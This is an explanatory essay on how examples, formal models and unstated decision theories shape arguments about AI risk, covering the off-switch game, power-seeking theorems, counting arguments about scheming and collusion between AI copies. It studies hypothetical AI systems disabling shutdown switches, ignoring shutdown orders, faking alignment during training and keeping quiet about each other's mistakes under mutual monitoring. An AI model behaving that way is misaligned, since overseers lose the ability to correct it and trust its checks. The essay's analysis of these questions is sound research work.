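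"Expertise" in this research means knowledge of a particular kind of task, so a job title is a poor guide to it. A machine-learning engineer may never have calculated an expected utility, and an economist who calculates them every week may not know what a reward function is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, has said that people have to learn utility through exercises. On that view, even a clear definition won't make someone an expert.

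When writing for newcomers, an author should probably calculate at least one case in full before introducing any symbols. A short list of premises may serve specialists better, with the calculation placed where they can skip it, because they may otherwise skim the familiar arithmetic and miss the one unusual assumption. This advice assumes that what helps people learn a method also helps them criticise an argument, which the experiments on expertise reversal don't establish.

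### The dispute over measuring cups

In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler of Ohio State University argued in Science that teachers should introduce mathematical ideas with abstract symbols. Students in their study learned a system of three elements in which combining any two gives one of the three. It works like adding 0, 1 and 2 and subtracting 3 from any total of 3 or more, so that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1.

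Some students learned a system of rules using meaningless shapes. Others learned it using pictures of measuring cups, working out how much liquid would be left over after combining them. The two groups learned about equally well. Both then had to work out a "children's game from another country", which involved objects such as a vase and followed the same rules. Students who had started with shapes answered 76% of the questions about the game correctly, compared with 44% for those who had started with cups.

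More concrete examples didn't seem to help. According to Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008), students who saw two or three still did no better than chance, even when the researchers explained how two of the examples were alike. When students had to find the similarities for themselves, about 44% did well. Sloutsky concluded that story problems could be excellent for testing what people had learned but were "bad instruments for teaching".

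De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, suspected that the final test favoured the students who had learned with shapes. A vase in the children's game is really another arbitrary symbol, since nothing about it suggests a quantity. They repeated the experiment in Belgium and gave some students a different final test, about slices of pizza:

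| Students learned with | Score on the children's game | Score on the pizza problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 75% | 73% |
| Measuring cups | 50% | 84% |

The original result held up, but only for the original test. Students who had learned with cups did better on the pizzas.

Trninic, Kapur and Sinha (2019), in *The Disappearing “Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math”*, found a flaw in the cup example. A third of a cup and two-thirds of a cup made a full cup, and the full cup stood for zero. This fits everyday intuition about liquid, but that intuition is wrong for a system in which 1 + 2 = 0. It also meant that two full cups combined to leave one full cup. Trninic and colleagues used an empty cup for zero instead. They also presented every system as a children's game, whereas in the original scenarios the students with shapes were archaeologists deciphering symbols and those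 with cups worked for a detergent company.

With these changes, the gap on the original kind of test almost disappeared. Among 76 Swiss undergraduates, those who had learned with shapes scored 78% and those who had learned with cups scored 73%, a difference that was not significant. The cups were much easier to learn from at the start, when the cups group scored 95% and the shapes group 70%. On a further test of formal arithmetic with five numbers, the cups group scored 78% and the shapes group 70%, though that gap became significant only after the researchers removed outliers.

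Trninic and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't be sure which change mattered, but they suspect the empty cup. They also criticised the two earlier studies for excluding students who scored below chance after the lesson. In their own data, only students who had learned with shapes scored that badly, so excluding them would have made learning with shapes look more effective, although not by enough to change the result.

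The dispute leaves little support for a general rule favouring either style. A concrete example can mislead people when its details don't match the structure of the idea, and the coffee robot may be one of these. Fetching coffee is a task that ends, and as LeCun pointed out, the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the cup. Readers could draw the wrong lesson from it about systems with open-ended goals, much as Kaminski's students may have done from the full cup.

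Extra detail can make an example less useful even when the example is sound. *The Cognitive Costs of Context* compared teaching examples with different amounts of context and concluded that narrative detail can help immediate performance but make it harder to apply the idea to something new later. People who judge alignment arguments usually need to apply the idea to something new, because the systems they care about won't resemble the one in the story.

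### From concrete to abstract by stages

Concreteness fading is an attempt to get the benefits of both styles. The teacher starts with a concrete case and gradually replaces it with more abstract versions, showing how each corresponds to the one before. *Making Concreteness Fading More Concrete* traces the idea to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who in 1966 described learning as moving from actions to images to symbols.

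McNeil and Fyfe (2012), in *“Concreteness fading” promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, tested concreteness fading with Kaminski's materials on 73 American undergraduates. One group started with measuring cups, then learned to represent them with the Roman numerals I, II and III, and finally moved to arbitrary symbols. A second group saw only symbols, and a third saw cups, pizzas and tennis balls. All three groups took tests immediately, one week later and three weeks later. The fading group averaged 22.85 out of 24 across the three tests, compared with 20.03 for the other two groups combined.

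Kaminski's team had also tried cups followed by symbols and found that symbols alone worked better, but they had only told students that the two systems followed similar rules. McNeil and Fyfe linked each cup to a numeral and each numeral to a symbol. They also found that the advantage of symbols over purely concrete examples shrank. Straight after the lesson, students taught with symbols scored 21.04 and those taught with concrete examples scored 16.65. Three weeks later the scores were 21.04 and 19.82, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

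In physics the results have been less encouraging. Kokkonen, Lichtenberger and Schalk (2022), in *Concreteness fading in learning secondary school physics concepts*, taught electromagnetic induction to 70 high-school students in stages. Starting with magnets and coils worked no better than starting with the equation. Lichtenberger, Kokkonen and Schalk (2024), in *Learning with multiple external representations in physics*, compared fading, which moves from the experiment to the diagrams to the equation, with showing all three together. Among 187 students, the two methods again did equally well, and the study ruled out a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The researchers also cite a study of electric circuits in which students did better with abstract diagrams first. One possible reason is that students often don't know what to look for in an experiment until they have some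 grasp of the concept.

The 2020 conference poster *Concrete to Abstract, Don't Reverse That* (Belkind, Xiong and colleagues) is closer to the task of catching bad arguments. The researchers taught students that correlation is not causation, a lesson many people can recite but struggle to apply to new data. Students applied it to new cases better when the lesson moved from concrete to abstract than the reverse.

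A writer can fade the shutdown argument in the same way. The first stage gives the robot a 10% risk of shutdown and a 15% risk of finding the café closed. The second stage replaces these numbers with p, the probability that somebody presses the switch if the robot leaves it alone, and c, the probability that tampering makes the robot miss its coffee. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 1 − p and disabling it has an expected utility of 1 − c, so the robot disables the switch only if c is smaller than p. The third stage replaces the robot with any agent and the coffee with any goal. A reader who reaches step 4 this way can see that it holds only if tampering helps more than it hinders for most goals.

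## What can a formal model of an agent leave unsaid?

Writing a formal model requires defining every term, but the model can still omit something the argument needs. A reader who checks the proof line by line will not find the omission, because no line mentions what is missing.

### A rocket and a moving Moon

Vojtech Kovařík, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson argue in *Extinction Risks from AI* that a model can help someone evaluate an argument only if it includes what the argument depends on. In their example, Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon. Bob expects it to miss because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle whether Bob is right, however accurately it describes the rocket. A crude model in which the Moon moves in a straight line is much more useful.

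Even that model leaves out the Moon's size. The Moon travels about a kilometre a second and has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at its current centre has just under half an hour to arrive before the Moon moves out of its path. A model can therefore pass the test and still be inadequate, but the test quickly rules out models that could never have helped.

Kovařík and his co-authors apply it to the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. Instead they ask what a model would need in order to evaluate one argument for it:

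| Step in the argument | What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things people care about must be hard to define in the model's basic terms | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A slightly wrong goal gives a system reason to disrupt the world | The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert parts |
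| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome must represent extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash |
| Restrictions on the system would fail | There must be ways round them, such as people to manipulate | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

Kovařík thinks practically all the formal models AI researchers have traditionally used don't meet these conditions. Many have no outcome that could represent extinction. The real world meets every condition, but nobody can calculate the best strategy in it. Researchers can solve simple Markov decision processes exactly, but these leave out most of what the argument is about.

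The three authors suspect that any model rich enough to evaluate the argument may be too complicated to analyse. In Kovařík's own earlier work, the models simple enough for a proof didn't contain the problem that his alignment proposal was supposed to solve, and when he added the problem he could no longer do the mathematics. The general claim is a conjecture, and the three leave open whether the question could be split into parts that simpler models can handle.

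A formal model can be adequate for one argument but not for another. Russell's toy MDP can't support useful conclusions about extinction, because the human in it is little more than an off switch, but it contains everything he needed for his narrower point about survival instincts.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a small model with a hopeful result. In it, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the person it works for would want it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her.

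Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If she never makes a mistake, the options compare as follows:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she will stop the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. (Like the coffee robot's calculation, this takes a decision theory for granted.)

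Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If she chooses by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better by ignoring her.

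The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only if she errs less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers only to someone whose error rate is lower than its own estimated chance of being wrong. Someone who remembers the result as "an uncertain robot will let people switch it off" could easily miss how uncertain the robot has to be.

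Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't hide this. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They then study a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, its incentive to wait is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Δ is how much better waiting is than the best alternative. μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is the benefit of her knowledge. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

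The paper also warns that a robot is less useful if it is made more uncertain than it should be. It names a limitation that the formula doesn't show. In the game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### A mistake the robot can't doubt

The theorem also requires the robot's beliefs to be sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they aren't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is, and learns about it from what she does.

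In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. The robot can learn from her orders which it is. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, making the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. That robot takes the risky action whatever she tells it. Half the time it loses 50, which lowers the average across all cases by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can't make up for that, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

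Adding an off switch doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot thinks carrying on is worth at least 2, so no order can persuade it to stop. Carey's robot is uncertain about what the person wants but certain of the formula it uses to represent those wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this robot, because its beliefs will not approach the truth as it learns.

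If programmers force the robot to obey a shutdown command, the person can first order the safe action, then shut the robot down if it disobeys. That strategy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But it stops working if the robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the places where the person can reach the switch.

The 10% figure is invented, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible. Carey's broader objection is that people want an off switch precisely for cases in which the programmers have made a mistake, and a guarantee that depends on the rest of the program being correct isn't much use in those cases. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves listed the effects of a wrong model as a subject for future work.

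Researchers are still working out what robots can learn in games of this sort. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a robot may never become certain of a person's goal, even if she always acts rationally, because the same action can be best for two goals. Suppose someone who wants tea has to use the kettle, while someone who wants coffee is equally likely to use the kettle or a coffee machine. If the robot starts out thinking tea and coffee equally likely, seeing her use the kettle raises the probability of tea only to two-thirds.

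### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Another group of results concerns agents with unspecified goals, unlike the robots in these games, whose goal is to help. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

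A small example shows what "most" means here. An agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and the other leads to a hall from which the agent can go to a café or a library and stay there for ever. The rewards for shutdown, the café and the library are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the café or the library has the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown.

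Turner and colleagues call the full set of such rearrangements an orbit. They prove that, under certain conditions, in every orbit at least as many members favour the option with more possibilities as favour the one with fewer. The main condition is that the larger set of possibilities contains a copy of the smaller one. In the example, the café is a copy of shutdown because each is a single place where the agent stays for ever.

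The result covers every reward function on the model's states, since each belongs to some orbit, but it doesn't imply that any particular one favours staying on. It also gives every rearrangement equal weight. According to a footnote in the paper, some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and according to the discussion, designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

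The paper defines power in a similar spirit, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent could expect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hall has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can choose between two places and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3.

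Gaining POWER and earning the most reward usually go together, but the paper includes an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. It also explicitly leaves open whether or when an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others. The two-door examples can't show this because they include only one agent.

Yet the discussion also contains the sentence "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The theorems support a claim about most rearranged rewards, for agents that find the best possible policy, but a reader could easily take "generally" as a forecast about real machines.

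In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the requirement that agents be optimal. They extended the result to any decision-maker that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. This covers many more agents, but the conclusion is still about most settings and doesn't establish which settings are likely.

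### From a count to a prediction

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad questioned whether such theorems support fears of catastrophe. In a 2026 paper, he returns to the gap between what would serve an agent's goals and what the agent will pursue, which he had earlier illustrated with his own unwillingness to rob a bank. He points out that fears of catastrophe require a still stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want some money, fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few try to rule the world.

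He makes three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues as support for that claim. The simplest is that the theorems are about keeping options open, which an agent could want to do so that it can save whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they didn't prove it.

In the next objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, and the only others are the café and the library, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in ten out of every twelve rearrangements, so most reward functions favour going there.

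If this predicts what agents would do, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If it doesn't, because a clever agent would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, the number of states is not a reliable guide to behaviour. Either way, the result depends on how the modeller divided the world into states.

The third objection is that counting the ways an agent's values could be rearranged doesn't show which values it is likely to have. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three-quarters of the rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system's goals come from its training, not from a random shuffle.

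This is the most damaging of the three, because the model doesn't represent training. But that also means the model can't support Thorstad's view that a superintelligent system trained on reasonably good data would probably learn not to disempower people. Such a system could understand what people value without sharing those values. Both sides need evidence about training, which counting reward functions can't provide.

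Tarsney responded to Thorstad's earlier paper by looking for a more general result. Turner and colleagues had assumed that the agent collects rewards along the way. Tarsney's agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and can have any utility function over the final outcomes. He calls its goals random if no outcome is favored in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. These assumptions are enough for his findings about survival and about choices that widen an agent's prospects in every direction.

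They aren't enough to compare every pair of situations. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a veto, the agent can rule out one of them and leave the other three equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, while each of the others has a probability of 1/6. The better choice depends on how easy the agent is to please:

| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
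|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Two agents can want different kinds of power even when neither has a favourite outcome known in advance. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of all agents with random goals. He thinks power is a better guide to the choices of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. It may be of little use where many agents limit one another. He also says he has given no reason to think that real AI systems will have random goals.

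Turner now severely criticizes his early work. Another researcher had told him that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for a human would probably involve being born with vast knowledge, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time and now says he was very wrong to. He still finds the theorems mathematically interesting and prefers the version about retargetable decision-makers, but he has called the counting arguments in two of his papers irrelevant and regrets spending thousands of hours on this line of work.

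### Most of what?

In a counting argument, we predict that something will have a property because most of the possibilities have it. The version in *counting arguments in ai safety* starts from the vast range of goals that a superintelligent AI might have. Only a tiny fraction of these goals are compatible with human survival, so without a good reason to think that training will select one of them, we should expect the AI's goals to be incompatible with it.

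*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacked a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be on its developers' side while planning to gain power. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed this argument in a report. According to the argument, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well during training. A system that behaves well for other reasons needs a more specific goal. So there are "more" possible schemers, and training will probably produce one.

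Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has answered all its training questions correctly and is then given ten new yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer them, and only one is entirely right. If each were equally likely, the network would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting them all right, but real networks often do well on questions they haven't seen.

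*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment in which many settings of a network fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a setting that scored 98.5%. Training doesn't pick at random from all the settings that fit the data, so the number of bad settings is weak evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

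Carlsmith agreed that his preferred version, which he calls the "hazy" counting argument, isn't rigorous. But he thought it reasonable to give the count some weight when there is nothing better to go on. If Bob lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know is that he ate out on Saturday, Chinese food seems a good guess.

Suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. The count misled us about his leisure, but that doesn't show that he avoids Chinese food. Carlsmith argued that, similarly, the fact that networks learn well doesn't show that training avoids schemers. To show that, we would need evidence that whatever makes training favour good answers also makes it favour honest goals. He said that such evidence, if it existed, could quickly outweigh the count.

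The restaurant example also shows why a count needs a stated unit. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but one in three if every cuisine is equally likely. The phrase "most of the possibilities" doesn't specify whether to count restaurants or cuisines.

Writers about AI can count goals, possible behaviours or settings of a network's parameters, or they can give shorter programs more weight. Turner thinks counting parameter settings is more relevant to training than counting behaviours, but that nobody understands networks well enough to count the settings that produce scheming. Belrose has asked how anyone who calls the space of possible minds "enormously broad" has measured it without making an arbitrary choice.

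Belrose and Pope's comparison shows that a count alone can't justify confidence that training will produce a schemer, but it doesn't show that training will produce something safe. Carlsmith's reply allows a cautious guess, but that guess could change a great deal with the choice of unit, so it is a poor basis for the word "most" in step 2 of the shutdown argument.

### Names that suggest too much

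Some of these arguments are more persuasive because of their wording. A mathematician can define "power" in any useful way, but readers may still bring the word's ordinary associations to the theorem.

| Term | Technical meaning | What a reader may take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Power", in the theorems of Turner and colleagues | How well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions | Control over other people |
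| "Optimal", in the same theorems | Earning the most reward possible in the model | What a highly capable system would do |
| "Tend to" | True for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as it is false for | Likely to happen |
| "Human", in the off-switch game | A rule that gives the chance of allowing an action, depending on its value | A person, who might be asleep or deceived |

Tarsney gives an example that shows how far the technical sense of power can be from the ordinary one. Some friends are ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that if anyone suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has taken power from anyone else. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power is more likely to reduce another's, but showing this needs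 a separate argument.

The word "reward" causes a similar problem. Turner argues that in current training methods, the reward mainly controls how strongly each example changes the system. But in everyday life a reward is something people want, so the name makes it seem natural that a system trained with rewards would want them too. A system might come to care about its reward, as Turner accepts that people partly do, but the name is no evidence that it will.

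Kovařík and his co-authors were wary of this, so they gave most of their conditions labels such as NC1 instead of descriptive names. Readers can do something similar by replacing the word with its definition. "Optimal policies tend to seek power" then becomes something like "for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as not, the highest-scoring policy leads to states from which high scores are easier to reach". This wording is clumsy, but few people would mistake it for a prediction about robots.

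## How does an argument come to assume a decision theory without stating it?

The shutdown argument starts from an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Two agents can follow this rule, agree about every fact and still choose differently, because expected utility depends on how likely each outcome is if the agent does a particular act, and decision theorists disagree about what "if" means here.

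The two main readings give different formulas:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): EU(a) = Σ U(w) × P(w | a)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): EU(a) = Σ U(w) × P(w | do(a))

P(w | a) is the probability of outcome w given that the agent has chosen a. P(w | do(a)) is the probability of w if an outside intervention set the agent's act to a. Umbrellas in the street are good evidence of rain, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. CDT counts only what an act causes, while EDT also counts what the act is evidence of.

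The formulas agree for the coffee robot because unscrewing the switch causes every relevant outcome that it is evidence for. An author who considers only such cases can write "highest expected utility" without noticing that there is a choice between formulas.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the formulas disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor examines a woman and then prepares two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if he expects her to take only that box, and nothing if he expects her to take both. She knows all this, and she chooses after he has finished.

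Suppose he is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. EDT treats her choice as evidence of what he predicted:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

CDT starts from the fact that her choice can't change what is in the box. If q is the probability that the million is already there:

- One box: q × $1,000,000
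- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

EDT recommends one box, and CDT recommends both whatever q is. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that the two theories disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so the predictor can be far from infallible.

CDT and EDT both maximise expected utility, but they calculate it differently, and by CDT's formula taking both boxes maximises it. Yet writers often describe the puzzle as a conflict between dominance (choosing what is better whatever the boxes contain) and maximising expected utility, which reserves the phrase "expected utility" for EDT's formula. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, introduces the puzzle this way. The wording does little harm there, because the paper goes on to mention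 both theories, but in an argument about AI the same phrase would leave readers to guess which formula was meant.

Neal blames 57 years of stalemate over Newcomb's problem on people arguing about it without concrete detail. He describes predictors that someone could build today from statistics about which kinds of people take one box, and he hopes everyone will then see that taking both boxes is right. That may be optimistic, since he also thinks many people would take one box even if the predictor were only 60% accurate.

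Neal is more convincing on how a story's details can change the decision problem. In a game-show scene by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle who is right 99% of the time has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, which seems foolish. But her classmates, included for colour, have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box. She can infer that philosophy students usually take both, and that the oracle has therefore left her opaque box empty. Neal points out that her own choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so evidential decision theory (EDT) would also recommend taking both.

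The short version has gaps too, because it doesn't specify how the predictor works. If he simulates the woman's thoughts in enough detail, she can't tell whether she is the real woman or the simulation, and a simulated choice does cause him to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either and cares only about what the real woman wins. Choosing one box then has a 50% chance of causing a $1 million gain, and costs at most $1,000. Neal concludes that in this case CDT recommends choosing one box.

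Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box without any such story. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes it as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision procedure to behave. If the predictor has worked out what her procedure will do, a different procedure would have led to a different prediction.

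### Two copies and one computer

People rarely meet predictors or duplicates of themselves, but developers can copy an AI system as often as they like. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such cases as having "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world".

Suppose two copies of a system share a computer. Each can keep to its share of the computing time or take more. If both keep to their shares, each gets a payoff of 3. If both take more, each gets 1. If only one takes more, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

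CDT treats the other copy's choice as settled. If p is the chance that the other shares:

- Take: 4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Share: 3p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Taking is better by exactly 1, whatever p is. EDT asks what each choice indicates about the other copy. If the two match with probability 0.9:

- Take: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3
- Share: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

An EDT agent therefore shares. If the probability of matching is m, sharing is worth 3m and taking is worth 4 − 3m, so the agent prefers sharing when m is above 2/3 and taking when it is below.

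Now compare a general argument of a kind that is easy to write:

1. Every agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.
2. Whatever other agents do, an agent gets more by taking more resources.
3. Therefore, any agent will take more resources.

Both copies can satisfy the first two lines, yet the conclusion is false of them if they use EDT. Line 1 doesn't specify a formula, and the words "whatever other agents do" in line 2 lead the reader to assume CDT's, by holding the others' choices fixed while varying the agent's own. EDT doesn't hold them fixed. To make the argument valid, an author could add that the agents use CDT, or that an agent's choice is no evidence of what the others will choose. This last premise is plausible for strangers with nothing in common, which may be why it goes unstated.

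Here is the same case as a story. At midnight, two copies of an AI system start work on a server in Rotterdam. One plans routes for ships and the other checks invoices. Each may use half the machine, but can claim more by marking its job as urgent. The route planner notes that nothing it does can affect what the other copy will do, so it marks its job as urgent. The other does the same, and by morning neither has finished.

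Readers of the story know that the systems are copies, so they will probably wonder whether the two think alike, a question that the phrase "other agents" doesn't raise. But the sentence that introduces CDT, which says that nothing the copy does affects the other, is true, so it reads as a fact about the server rather than a rule for choosing. An author could replace it with "the other copy will probably do whatever this one does", which is also true, and end the story with both jobs finished. Because a character has to decide somehow, the story follows one theory and never shows readers the alternative. Doing the calculation under both theories shows that there is a choice between them.

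### What does "90% similar" mean?

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the sharing problem. They told each model to maximise its own points, and told it how similar its decision-making was to the other player's, from 0% to 100%.

Six of the nine models never cooperated at a similarity of 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a similarity of 80%, its highest rate, and never at higher similarities. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own score and hardly ever about the common good, so most of the cooperation was not generosity. When similarity was not mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially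 every time. That result alone would have made "Any agent will take more" look like a safe generalisation.

The researchers also had trouble with the word "similar". Their first prompt said only that the model was some percentage similar to its opponent. The models read this in at least three incompatible ways, so the team rewrote it. Even a clear percentage leaves open what the other player does when it doesn't match. In the computing-time example, a copy that doesn't match does the opposite, which puts the threshold at 2/3. Many of the models in the experiment assumed instead that a player who wasn't copying their choice would defect. With a similarity of s, sharing is then worth 3s and taking is always worth 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. An EDT agent that is "50% similar" to its neighbour would take on the first reading and share on the second.

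Some models cooperated because of a score even when Kundu and colleagues told them it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the score as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. EDT gives no reason to do that, because random tosses aren't evidence of how anyone will choose.

Assuming that AI systems use EDT would therefore be a rash way to repair the general argument. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested models from early 2026, and its title points to a further difficulty. "Smoking" refers to a puzzle in which a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent following CDT would smoke, but one applying EDT in the simplest way would not, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. A model that takes one box and also smokes fits neither theory in its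 simplest form.

DTBench, a test of reasoning about such problems, measures a model's skill separately from which decision theory its answers favour. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130, with no correct answers, about which theory the model favours. Even a model whose answers to those 130 consistently favour one theory might act differently when carrying out a task.

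### Systems that don't plan ahead

Some alignment researchers hope to build myopic systems, which respond to their current situation and don't plan ahead. The argument that these systems would be safe is roughly that the benefits of deception come later, and a myopic system doesn't pursue later benefits, so it won't deceive anyone.

A system with no interest in the future may still have a reason to collude with its present copies, depending on its decision theory. Suppose two copies check each other's work, with the same rewards as before: 3 each if both keep quiet about the other's mistakes, 1 each if both report them, 4 for reporting alone and 0 for keeping quiet alone. If the copies make the same choice 90% of the time, EDT recommends silence, even though the rewards are immediate. MacDermott and colleagues similarly warn about plans that rely on AI systems to police one another. Someone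 who writes that a myopic system "has no reason to collude" has assumed CDT or something close to it.

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger tried to state the assumption openly in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). Like an agent using causal decision theory (CDT), an LCDT ("lonely CDT") agent has a causal model of the world. Before each choice, it cuts the last link in every path from its act to any other agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It then chooses as if its act could not influence any of those decisions. Deceiving someone means influencing their decisions, so the agent should have no reason to deceive.

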